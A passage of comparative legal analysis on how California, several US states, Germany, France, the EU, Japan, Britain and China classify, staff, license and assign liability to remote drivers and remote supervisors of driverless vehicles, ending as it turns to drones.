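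The power to stop is in the assistant's column because every assistant in California must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This power does not make the assistant a driver, even on the British approach, unless the vehicle also needs the assistant to keep watch and use it. The requirement exists largely for emergencies, when assistants must also be able to follow first responders' instructions and make the vehicle move as an emergency official directs.

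The difference in licences matters most for trucks. California's 2026 rules allow driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which the DMV had previously excluded. A remote driver of such a vehicle must meet the federal standards for a commercial licence and the limits on hours. California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, gives these limits as 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period on duty. It notes that remote drivers of cars have no limit on their hours, although a taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day.

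A remote assistant for a truck needs only an ordinary valid licence. The same rules allow the assistant to make routing decisions when the police close a road, but prohibit relying only on consumer mapping programs, which may not show where a heavy vehicle can legally go. Someone who has never qualified to drive a truck can therefore help choose its detour, and the company's training determines whether they know about low bridges and weight limits.

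Company records matter more for assistants because the state does not license them individually. The manufacturer must keep a list of its assistants and the requests each can handle. The committee's paper states that companies must also tell the DMV who their assistants are. Section 227.40 does not require this, though another provision refers to removing assistants from a testing permit.

Neither section limits the number of vehicles per person. For assistants, the manufacturer must describe how it assigns requests and "the process for determining how many agents are required" at a given time. It could use one assistant for five cars or one for fifty, as long as it explains the method. The DMV can question the method when it reviews the application, but outsiders have no set number to check the company against.

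### Emergency calls and the notice of noncompliance

AB 1777, a 2024 state law, added two duties that apply whether the remote person drives or advises. Both took effect in July 2026.

California requires an autonomous vehicle company to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Somebody with "situational awareness" of the vehicle must answer within 30 seconds. Passenger robotaxis also need a voice device that lets an official beside the car reach a remote person equally fast. The company's staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the legislature passed AB 1777 in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials. In December 2025, before the 30-second limit applied, Waymo left a dispatcher's call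 on hold for 53 minutes during a blackout in the city.

The rule gives a company 30 seconds to answer officials such as fire chiefs, but sets no deadline for clearing the road. It also does not cover requests for help that a vehicle sends, so a company could answer every fire chief promptly while its cars waited several minutes for an assistant. That wait may matter more to drivers and officials stuck behind a stationary car.

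The statute and the regulations also differ on who must answer. The regulations allow "remote operations support personnel", including customer support and dispatchers, to answer, but the statute requires a "remote human operator", a term it does not define, who has situational awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody could meet that requirement literally for a large fleet, so a more workable reading is that the person who answers must be able to find and view any vehicle quickly. The statute also requires this person to be able to immobilise the vehicle, so a call handler who can only pass on a message would not be enough.

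The second duty deals with traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to ticket, but since 1 July 2026 has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. (The committee's paper gives 1 January, but the date in the adopted rules is July.) The officer must confirm that the automated technology was engaged, and leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration documents. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent.

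The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the notice carries no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do after receiving one. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's announcement when it adopted the rules, makes the notice sound like a ticket by saying that police could now "cite AV companies for moving violations". The DMV also relies on the company to report itself after a traffic stop, because the officer has to send the department a copy of the notice only when there was no stop.

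Still, a notice can have more serious consequences than a fine. The DMV can demand sensor data and video, and under the new rules it can restrict a permit without suspending it. For example, it could limit the fleet's size, hours or area of operation, or require a person to ride in the vehicle. Before 2026 it could formally only suspend or revoke a permit. Losing night-time service would cost a company with thousands of cars far more than the fine for running a red light.

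The notice applies only to violations in autonomous mode, which by definition excludes remote driving. If a remote assistant gives a wrong answer and the car then passes a school bus, as happened in Austin, the system was still driving, so the manufacturer gets the notice. If a remote driver steers the car past the bus, the officer cannot use the notice and would need to ticket the driver, who may be hundreds of miles away. The DMV issues remote drivers' permits, so it should be possible to identify the driver.

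### SB 1246 and the duties from 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The final version is much narrower than earlier ones. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis from May, describes a version that required a fixed ratio of at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a later version, amended on 18 May, that required assistants, as well as drivers, to be in the United States and hold California licences. The signed text has neither requirement, but summaries of the bill can be misleading. The one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) still lists both, even though the signed text appears below it.

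The signed text has three main groups of duties.

- Staffing. Remote drivers or assistants must be able to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. The company must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions in its own plans. There is an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside its control.
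- Location and licence. A remote driver must be in the United States and hold a licence of the right class that is valid for driving in California.
- Response on the ground. The company must immediately send a "local incident technician" when a crash or breakdown leaves a vehicle blocking traffic, or when an emergency official requests one. If a shared fault stops much of its fleet, it must tell local authorities where the vehicles are.

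The staffing duty requires a result rather than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles. This suits a technology whose need for help keeps changing, since a ratio of one to three would soon be wasteful for cars that rarely need it. But the duty sets no time limit for "immediately", and each company plans for peak demand using its own estimate of the peak, so the DMV will find it hard to prove a violation before something goes wrong.

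The statute's definition of "remote driver" appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of "remote assistant" closely follows the regulations, but it defines a remote driver as a person who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task fallback", while the regulations cover the driving task as well as the fallback. Read literally, the statute's definition covers someone who takes over after a failure but not someone who remotely drives a car from the depot to a customer's door in normal service.

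This definition applies only to the new chapter on incidents. The location and licence rule is in a different chapter, which does not define "remote driver". A court would probably apply the DMV's broader definition, because it would make little sense to let a person drive every day from abroad but require them to be in the United States for a breakdown. Anyone copying the California law should use the regulations' wording.

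The statute's fines are also narrower than one summary suggests. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's county transportation authority, lists fines of up to $10,000 per vehicle for blocking emergency services and up to $5,000 for other violations. In the statute, the $5,000 fine applies only to the section on incident technicians and fleet failures. The $10,000 fine applies when a vehicle obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has requested a technician. A city or county has to sue to collect either fine. The statute sets no fine for employing a remote driver abroad or for having too few assistants. A company must certify that it meets the staffing duty before the DMV renews or expands its permit, but no similar condition covers the location rule.

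### Staff outside the United States

Under the 2026 regulations, remote drivers and assistants can work from another country. Both need a valid driving licence, and the DMV confirmed to the California Assembly Transportation Committee that a foreign licence counts. From July 2028, SB 1246 will require remote drivers to be in the United States, but assistants will still be able to work abroad.

That distinction determines whether Waymo can keep using all of its agents in the Philippines. Waymo says its agents advise and never drive. If so, the law does not require it to move any of them. If a court or the DMV decided that some of their commands amounted to driving, the people who give those commands would have to be in the United States. The line between advice and control has so far mostly affected training and permits, but in 2028 it will also affect where a company can hire.

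The legislature's stated reasons would support a wider rule. In its findings, it declared that people "remotely controlling or providing remote input" must be in the country to reduce the risk of longer delays, and that remote assistants need to understand California traffic law. Yet no section of the statute imposes either requirement on assistants. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, opposed the ratio and the California licence requirement in the earlier bill. It also noted that the DMV was already finishing its own rules after three rounds of public comment.

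Delay is the weaker of the legislature's two reasons for restricting assistants. The extra tenth of a second from Waymo's centres abroad rarely matters to a stationary car waiting for an answer. It could matter a great deal for remote driving, which is where the final law applies the restriction.

Knowledge of local law is a better reason for concern, because an assistant may have to decide what a sign or signal means. A foreign licence shows that its holder can drive, but not that they know when California requires traffic to stop for a school bus. The training rule does not clearly require this knowledge. Companies must test assistants on the automated system, the escalation process and the software tools, and check that they are ready for each type of request, but the rule does not mention traffic law. Moving the job to the United States would not guarantee this knowledge either. The agent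 who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. A test on the road rules of the state where the cars operate would address the problem more directly than a rule about location.

It is also not entirely clear which licence remote drivers will need. According to SFCTA's summary, they must have a US licence, but the statute requires one "valid for operation in California". California allows many visitors to drive on licences from home, so a foreign licence might qualify if its holder is working in the United States. The legislature dropped the explicit requirement for a California licence, which makes it harder to argue that the statute still requires one.

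### Who answers for a mistake

California has no special liability rule for remote staff. The DMV considered a liability provision in 2017 but deleted it. According to *Driverless Vehicles Soon to Be a Reality on California’s Roads* (2018), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the department reasoned that existing law already had "well-established principles" for deciding fault in crashes. Their liability therefore depends on ordinary traffic and negligence law, which was not written with remote staff in mind.

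A remote driver who carelessly hits a cyclist can be personally liable for negligence and, in principle, for traffic offences, much like any other working driver, because they were driving. Their employer is normally liable as well, because employers are responsible for their employees' negligence at work. In practice the cyclist would claim against the company. A manufacturer that tests vehicles in California has to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages.

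The legal position of a remote assistant is less certain. The assistant was not driving, so offences that only a driver can commit do not apply, and the notice of noncompliance goes to the manufacturer. An injured person could still argue that the assistant gave the answer negligently and that the employer is responsible for it. They could also argue that the vehicle was defective because it acted on a wrong answer without checking it. The second argument does not require proof that the assistant owed the injured person a duty of care, but it may require expensive evidence about the software.

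Both routes usually make a company liable, though not always the same one. The regulations allow remote staff to be employees, contractors or "designees" of the manufacturer. A business is not automatically liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, so a manufacturer might argue that the firm running its call centre is liable instead. A court could reject this argument because the manufacturer holds the permit and designed the system that sent the request for help. The rules would be clearer if they made the permit holder responsible for the acts of all its remote staff, as the Law Commission proposed for Britain.

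### Other states

Several states identify the legal driver by starting with the automated system instead of the remote person. Texas's 2017 statute made the owner of the automated driving system the operator while the system is engaged, but only for deciding whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. A 2025 law added a state authorisation for companies that run driverless vehicles commercially. Naming the owner as operator gives the police someone to ticket, but it does not settle who pays for an injury, or who the operator is when a remote driver has taken over and the system is no longer engaged.

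Florida's 2019 law makes an engaged automated driving system the operator, whether or not anyone is in the vehicle. This removes any doubt about whether a passenger or a remote assistant is driving, but it is open to Koopman's objection to making a computer responsible.

Florida also separately defines a "teleoperation system" as equipment that lets a "remote human operator" supervise or perform some or all of the driving task. That operator must be in the United States and hold a licence from a US jurisdiction. Florida's rule will be nine years old when California's takes effect. It also covers more people, because a remote human operator is someone who engages or monitors the vehicle, even if they cannot steer it. It is unclear whether this includes an assistant who sees a car only after it sends a request. A company could argue that a brief look is not monitoring, and Florida could reply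 that the assistant is supervising part of the driving task while the request is open.

West Virginia's definition of a "human driver" covers only people in the vehicle, so a person who drives a car remotely falls outside it. If no automated system is engaged, neither a human nor a machine counts as the driver under the statute. General traffic law may still cover the remote driver, since definitions of a driver often include anyone in actual physical control of a vehicle. An operator who plans to drive remotely in such a state should get a written answer from the regulator before starting.

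The same robotaxi can therefore have a different legal operator on each side of a state line, even with the same software and remote staff. For operation (b), in which the robotaxi asks for advice, police would turn to the manufacturer in California and the system's owner in Texas, while Florida's statute treats the system as the operator. None of these states would treat the remote assistant as the driver. The states differ more over operation (a), where California recognises a remote driver and West Virginia's definition of a human driver excludes one.

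### The federal question

Federal law has no common definition of a remote driver. Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment, while states license drivers and enforce traffic rules. Automated driving blurs that division because the vehicle does the driver's work.

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but left licensing and traffic law to them. The Senate never passed it. Another bill with the same name came before the House in 2026.

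A federal law of that kind would affect some of California's duties more than others. The licence and location of a remote driver look like licensing matters, and SB 1246 declares that regulating drivers is a traditional state power. The legislature may have included that statement to prepare for a federal challenge. The duty to have enough communications capacity is more open to challenge, since a manufacturer could describe it as a rule about how the vehicle's systems perform. The same is true of the assistant's power to stop the vehicle, which depends on equipment the manufacturer has to build in.

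## Applying road laws that name a remote supervisor

Some countries now treat a driverless car as having no driver. Their laws create a role for a person or company outside the vehicle and list the duties of that role. Comparing a remote operator's task with those duties is usually enough to classify the operator under such a law. The definition of driving still matters in borderline cases, because a supervisor who starts steering usually becomes a driver.

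German law requires a technical supervisor for operation (b), the robotaxi that requests advice. It requires a driver, seated elsewhere, for operation (a), the remotely driven car. Remote driving has had its own ordinance since December 2025.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended on 12 May 2026, requires a vehicle with an "autonomous driving function" to be able to perform the driving task by itself, without a driver, in an approved operating area. Much of the equipment the vehicle must have connects it to the "Technische Aufsicht" (technical supervisor), a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

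Under German law, a supervised vehicle therefore still counts as autonomous. The car must operate without permanent monitoring, but the supervisor must be able to switch it off at any time. The law thus treats a human's ability to intervene as a condition of autonomy rather than as evidence against it.

Part of the reason is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which assumes that every moving vehicle has a driver. Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, which contains the government's reasons for the 2021 bill, relies on recommendations from a United Nations working party on road safety. The government read them as permitting autonomous vehicles if at least one person can deactivate them, whether that person is inside or outside and however far away. Article 34 bis, part of the convention since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as met if an automated driving system complies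 with domestic rules on its technology and operation. A country drafting a law today therefore has less need of a remote off switch to satisfy the treaty, though it may still want one for safety.

The Act sets out how the car and the supervisor work together. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line.

1. The car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
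2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and must approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If the system can't handle some other problem, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of approving one, but the car must still carry it out itself. The car must also check the manoeuvre and stop safely if it would endanger anyone. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes this kind of refusal a technical condition for approval, while the American companies that answered Senator Markey offered it as an assurance.

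That condition might not have prevented the Austin school bus incident, because a car acting on a wrong answer may detect no danger. It is also unclear how the Act applies to a question of fact like the one in Austin, where the agent did not approve a manoeuvre. A cautious operator would treat any answer that sets the car moving as an approval, and give the agent enough data to judge the manoeuvre as well as answer the question.

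The Act also requires the supervisor to deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals the need, to assess the vehicle's status signals and take any safety measures required, and to contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. Each duty arises from something the vehicle does or reports, and none requires the supervisor to watch the road, so the role matches remote assistance. A car that was safe only because its supervisor watched constantly would not meet the definition of an autonomous vehicle, whatever the company called the job.

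Testing is an exception, because the Act requires a supervisor to be physically present and to monitor the test vehicle at all times. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies cannot learn how passengers and staff cope with an empty driver's seat while a responsible person has to be there. It wants the law to expressly allow driverless testing.

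### Who can hold the post and for how many cars

The detailed requirements are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that the same law amended in May 2026. The vehicle's keeper (roughly, the person or company that runs it for its own purposes) must appoint a supervisor or, if qualified, do the job itself. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. More than three penalty points disqualify a candidate.

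These requirements are much stricter than California's, where a remote assistant needs company training and any valid driving licence. But the German supervisor can use helpers, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year and test them on simulated breakdowns. Helpers with the right licence may approve manoeuvres. One engineer could therefore serve as supervisor while several helpers respond to the cars.

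Neither the Act's provisions on autonomous driving nor the main sections of the 2022 ordinance limit the number of vehicles per supervisor. One person may supervise several, as long as they can perform their duties for all of them. The hardest duty may be investigating stops. When a car has entered a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary before letting the car continue, and must document the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until someone has fixed it. If the car endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the investigation can wait.

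One supervisor might easily manage twenty cars on a quiet afternoon. If a network fault stopped all twenty, the same supervisor would have to investigate every stop and contact the passengers in every car at once. Helpers can share this work, so an authority reviewing an application should ask how many people are on shift, as well as who holds the post.

The ordinance also makes the keeper prove that deactivation and approval are possible in the operating area "at any time". The authority must withdraw its permission if this is no longer assured. Bitkom argues that the phrase is unclear when a connection drops briefly, such as when the car switches networks. It wants the requirement to count as met if the system performs continuously and has suitable backups.

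The Road Traffic Act already addresses part of this by requiring a car to put itself into a minimal risk condition when the radio connection breaks off. But it doesn't specify how long an interruption must last to count as a break. Bitkom's proposal would keep operators from losing a permit over a trivial gap, but without a maximum duration it could also excuse long periods in which nobody can stop the car.

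### Germany's remote driver

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) governs operation (a). This ordinance on remotely driven cars, buses and goods vehicles took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. Operators can also rely on individual exemptions under the older vehicle rules, but the ordinance takes priority from 1 January 2027.

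The ordinance makes the remote person the driver for as long as they control the vehicle "or must control it". Because of the second condition, they remain the driver even if they let go of the wheel or leave the desk. The definition depends on what the person is doing, not on the car's software, so it covers both cars from the comparison of the four tests. California's autonomous vehicle rules cover only the one with a Level 4 system.

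| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Legally the driver? | No | Yes |
| Vehicles at once | No number set | One |
| Qualifications | Technical degree or certificate, manufacturer's training, licence for the vehicle class | Aged 21 or over, licence for the vehicle class held for three years, keeper's training |
| Relationship to the keeper | Appointed by the keeper, or the keeper in person | Employee of the keeper |
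| Location | The section on the post sets no location | In Germany |
| Connection | Stable and secure; the car stops safely if it breaks off | Total delay of 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed |

The remote driver must be employed by the vehicle's keeper, which closes the gap that California leaves open for contractors. The keeper's insurance must also cover the driver's liability.

During remote driving, the one-vehicle rule bars a person only from "driving" a second vehicle. A technical supervisor does not drive, so the rule, read literally, lets someone steer one car while serving as technical supervisor for several others. A keeper should not rely on this reading, because the keeper has to ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties, and a person steering through traffic could hardly assess another car's manoeuvre at the same time.

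The remote driving ordinance also sets a numerical limit on latency, which the Ohio researchers could not find in any American standard. Latency is the time the picture takes to appear on the operator's screen plus the time a command takes to reach the steering or brakes. The total may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the keeper takes extra precautions. Above that limit, the driver must slow down until the car travels no further during the delay than it would in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. If *v* is the original speed and *t* the measured delay in seconds, the adjusted speed is *v* × 0.2 ÷ *t*.

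At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h, which keeps that distance the same. Motional's two delays came to 0.38 seconds, which would mean about 26 km/h under the same formula. The driver's desk must show the current delay and the stopping distance, including the distance the car covers before a command arrives. Showing these figures is more practical than a fixed limit alone, because the mobile connection, and with it the permitted speed, varies from street to street.

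Some operations fall under both sets of rules. A robotaxi might drive itself across a city and then, at the edge of its operating area, hand over to someone who drives it remotely to a depot. The first part requires a technical supervisor and the second requires a remote driver, with separate approvals for the vehicle and the area. If the same person does both jobs, they must meet both sets of requirements, and their legal status changes at the handover.

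The keeper's records should show when that happened. The Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store the times the driving function was switched on and off, the times of approvals, and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim.

### Who pays after a crash in Germany

In both operations, the keeper must compensate an injured person even if nobody was careless, unless the cause was force majeure. For death or injury, the Road Traffic Act caps this liability at €5 million per event for an ordinary vehicle and €10 million when an autonomous driving function was operating. For property damage, the caps are €1 million and €2 million.

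Suppose a car injures several pedestrians and their losses total €8 million. If the car was driving itself, they can recover the whole sum from the keeper without proving fault. If someone was driving it remotely, the higher cap does not appear to apply, because no autonomous function was in use. The keeper would owe €5 million, and the pedestrians would have to prove negligence under general civil law to recover the other €3 million.

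The burden of proof also differs between remote drivers and technical supervisors. A driver is liable alongside the keeper unless the damage was not the driver's fault, so in practice a remote driver has to disprove carelessness. This presumption of fault applies only to drivers, so an injured person who sues a technical supervisor must prove negligence under the general law. The supervisor can still be liable for approving an obviously dangerous manoeuvre, and could be prosecuted for negligently injuring someone.

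The distinction between remote drivers and supervisors is reasonable, since a remote driver controls the car throughout and a supervisor sees only what the car sends. But it also gives companies a reason to describe borderline work as supervision. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car at fixed steering angles would be a good test. If the agent using it chooses the angle, the agent is probably a remote driver under German law and would have to be in Germany.

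### France and the European Union

French law first defines the remote work and then limits who may do it. DGITM quotes the transport code's definition of "remote intervention", which covers activating or deactivating the system, instructing it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, accepting a manoeuvre it proposes, and changing the route or the passenger stops. Only an authorised person licensed to drive that category of vehicle may intervene remotely.

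The French definition of remote intervention includes route changes, which makes it wider than remote assistance is often thought to be. A dispatcher who tells a car's navigation system to change its route is not driving, in France or under J3016, but in France the instruction is still a remote intervention. A company that lets ordinary customer service staff reroute its vehicles could therefore break the authorisation rule even if nobody touches a driving control.

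Under the French decree of 2 August 2022, the "operator" carries out remote interventions according to the system's procedures, and the "supervisor" is responsible for checking that staff follow those procedures. The German technical supervisor deals with vehicles, so the nearest French equivalent is the operator, and translating the job titles literally can mislead.

Under French law, a vehicle still counts as automated when someone supervises it remotely. DGITM explains that the system takes the supervisor's instruction into account but remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre safely, even when the instruction overrides what it was going to do. DGITM's paper is guidance on method and does not bind the ministry. Remote driving falls outside this definition of supervision, so operation (a) needs a different legal basis. Other remote work, such as helping passengers, may also fall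 outside the definition but still affect safety. Staff who do such work need authorisation under the operator's own safety management system.

The French definition does not limit the number of vehicles per operator. The practical check on that number is the safety demonstration, which must cover the operator's role. Under France's 1985 law on road accidents, victims can claim compensation without proving fault. They claim from the driver or keeper of a vehicle involved, and so normally from its insurer. Since the 2021 reforms, the manufacturer can be criminally responsible if a fault causes injury while the automated system has control under its conditions of use.

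EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It allows a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle to perform the tasks of an on-board operator if that is safe. The remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, which therefore stays automated. According to DGITM, a vehicle whose safety concept includes such an operator must let that person see its interior and surroundings, receive video calls from passengers, and open a powered door. The recorder must store requests in both directions, and the tests must include a case in which the operator is absent.

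The regulation does allow a person outside the vehicle to drive it by remote control at low speed, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre, as long as they can see it directly and stay within 10 metres. Someone beside a stranded shuttle can therefore drive it to the kerb, but someone in a control centre can only send it a request to move. DGITM described the French and EU texts as they stood in January 2024, so anyone drafting from these definitions should check the current consolidated versions for amendments.

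The phrase "where applicable" in the EU definition lets a manufacturer design a vehicle that needs no remote operator. Germany accepts an EU approval in place of its own vehicle permit, but its Road Traffic Act still requires an approved operating area and equipment for a technical supervisor. A car that meets the EU conditions without a remote operator would therefore still need a technical supervisor to drive on German roads.

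The EU definition contains no staffing ratio. National road law and product liability law determine who pays after a crash, not type approval. A new EU directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It may help someone injured because a vehicle followed a remote operator's bad advice, since they could claim against the manufacturer for a defect without proving that the operator was careless.

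The United Nations has also been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems. In February 2026 Bitkom still described it as a future regulation and urged Germany to align its safety standard with it. Such a regulation deals with how authorities approve vehicles, and would not by itself decide who may serve as a supervisor under national law.

### Japan

Japan's Road Traffic Act has included a similar role since 1 April 2023. The Act calls driverless operation at roughly Level 4 "specified automated operation" and excludes it from the legal meaning of driving. A company needs permission from the public safety commission in the prefecture where it wants to operate, and must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor". The supervisor either rides in the vehicle or works remotely with equipment that shows the state of the vehicle and the road.

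The remote supervisor must make sure that this equipment is working and end the operation immediately if it is not. After a crash, the supervisor must make sure that the emergency services are told and that someone goes to the scene. These tasks don't involve steering, and the vehicle remains in automated operation while the supervisor watches. If someone took over the steering remotely, the vehicle would no longer be in specified automated operation, and the ordinary rules for drivers would apply.

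The Act allows one person to watch several vehicles and sets no maximum. An applicant has to submit a plan for the operation, so the commission can question its staffing. The approved number can therefore differ between a shuttle on a quiet fixed route and a taxi service in a city centre. This is flexible, but a company cannot tell from the Act how many vehicles each person may watch.

Compensation for injury mainly comes from whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit, under a separate law on car accidents. That person or company can avoid liability only by proving, among other things, that it took due care and that the vehicle had no defect. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to show that the supervisor made a mistake.

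### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who may have to take over, from journeys without one. A robotaxi that drives without a user-in-charge needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The operator will normally be a company, and the Act gives its remote staff no personal title comparable to the one in German law.

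Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. Remote staff can therefore check on a vehicle to plan its route without ending its self-driving status, but not watch for hazards in order to stop it. The Act's test is close to the Law Commission's definition of remote driving.

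The Act does not set a number of vehicles per member of staff, and it leaves the details of the operator's licence to regulations. When a vehicle causes an injury while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A separate "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine that entity and the licensed operator, so a failure to respond to a stranded car need not lead to a case against the staff member on duty.

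Most of this system was not operating when the Act passed in May 2024. In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and bring forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026. The pilots use a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, so an operator planning a British service before full implementation should check the terms of its permit before relying on the Act's general description of a licensed operator. The Act creates no licence for remotely driving an ordinary car, as in operation (a).

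### China

China has the clearest staffing ratio for remote supervision. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued trial guidelines on using automated vehicles for transport services. They allow fully automated taxis to use a "remote safety operator" instead of one on board if the city government agrees and the service is safe. The service must have at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Other commercial vehicles generally still need a driver or safety operator on board.

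A taxi with a remote safety operator can still count as fully automated. The operator replaces the person who would otherwise ride along, so the company has to train its operators to respond in an emergency. The guidelines specify how many operators to employ, but they are less precise than the German Act about which commands a vehicle may accept and which it must refuse, so it is less clear how much control the operators have.

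A fixed ratio is easy to check, since an inspector can count the staff and the cars, but it is a poor measure of workload. One person may be unable to handle three taxis stuck at different junctions, yet able to supervise thirty that almost never need help. Still, the Chinese rule prevents obvious understaffing better than California's SB 1246, where a duty to respond immediately replaced the same ratio.

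Shenzhen's city regulations, in force since August 2022, make the owner or manager liable when a fully automated vehicle with no driver is at fault in an accident. An injured person therefore does not need to work out whether the remote safety operator was driving. If a defect caused the accident, the owner or manager can then claim against the manufacturer or seller.

### The case for a named post and the risk of misplaced blame

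When a law names a remote supervisor and lists the supervisor's duties, the authority knows whom to check and the company knows what that person must be able to do. After a crash, a court can ask whether the supervisor performed a listed duty. Without such a list, it has to decide whether answering a question about an object in the road amounts to driving. Requiring the post also prevents a company from treating remote support as optional and cutting it when money is short.

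One objection to these laws is that the title "technical supervisor" can make someone look more powerful than they are. The supervisor did not design the car, choose its sensors or decide how many other cars would request help. If the car sends a misleading picture and the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the approval is the easiest mistake to find in the log. The supervisor is also easy to identify, because the German authorities can require the car's keeper to supply the name.

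The German rules give some protection against this. The duty to approve applies only if the car has sent enough data for a judgement. The duty to deactivate begins when the car sends a signal, so a supervisor who receives no signal does not breach it by failing to notice a hazard. The protection is weaker when helpers do the work, because the engineer who holds the post may never have seen the car that crashed, and the Act gives no title to the helper who approved the manoeuvre.

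Bitkom wants to let a company hold the post of remote supervisor and assign its tasks to staff. This would describe a large control room more accurately, because decisions made by many people would no longer be attributed to one. It would also make fleets easier to expand, which is one of Bitkom's stated aims, so authorities would have reason to look closely at staffing. If Germany adopts the idea, it should keep the individual qualifications and require a record of who made each decision. Without these safeguards, the rule is meant to protect supervisors but could make it harder to find out whether anybody competent was on duty.

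Australia also plans to make a corporation responsible for the safety of an automated driving system, under a proposed national law described in *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues, 2026). Whether a business has that role depends on its influence over safety-critical decisions, so even a firm that only provides remote monitoring may need to check whether the role applies to it. Ministers have agreed to allow conditional deployment in selected places from 2027.

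Influence over decisions is a good basis for assigning responsibility because it reflects who has control. A remote supervisor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a clear alarm, but the company should be held responsible for giving that supervisor too many cars or too little information. The table compares current posts on this and other points.

| Law and post | Does the vehicle stay autonomous? | Several vehicles at once? | What the holder must be able to do | Who is liable for injury |
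|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | Yes | Yes, no number set | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, contact passengers | Keeper, without fault; supervisor if proved negligent |
| Germany: remote driver | No, a person is driving | No | Drive within the delay limit | Keeper, without fault; driver unless not at fault |
| France: remote intervention operator | Yes | No number in the definition | Instruct the system, accept its manoeuvres, change routes | Driver or keeper, normally through an insurer |
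| EU: remote intervention operator | Yes | No number in the definition | See inside and around the vehicle, speak to passengers, open a powered door | National law decides; the manufacturer for defects |
| Japan: specified automated operation supervisor | Yes | Yes, no maximum in the Act | Monitor the vehicle, end the operation if the equipment fails, respond to crashes | Whoever runs the vehicle, with narrow defences |
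| Great Britain: licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Yes, unless someone monitors it in order to intervene immediately | Yes, no number in the Act | Detect and deal with problems during the journey | Insurer first, then whoever was at fault |
| China: remote safety operator for taxis | Yes | Yes, up to three | Respond in an emergency in place of someone on board | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |

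## Classifying a drone flown or watched from a distance

The law classes a drone as "unmanned" because nobody on board can control it, regardless of what its software can do. A drone that a person must steer with two thumbsticks is therefore in the same category as one that flies a whole delivery by itself. This difference in automation can determine whether a road vehicle has a driver, but in aviation it mostly affects whether the person on the ground counts as a pilot.

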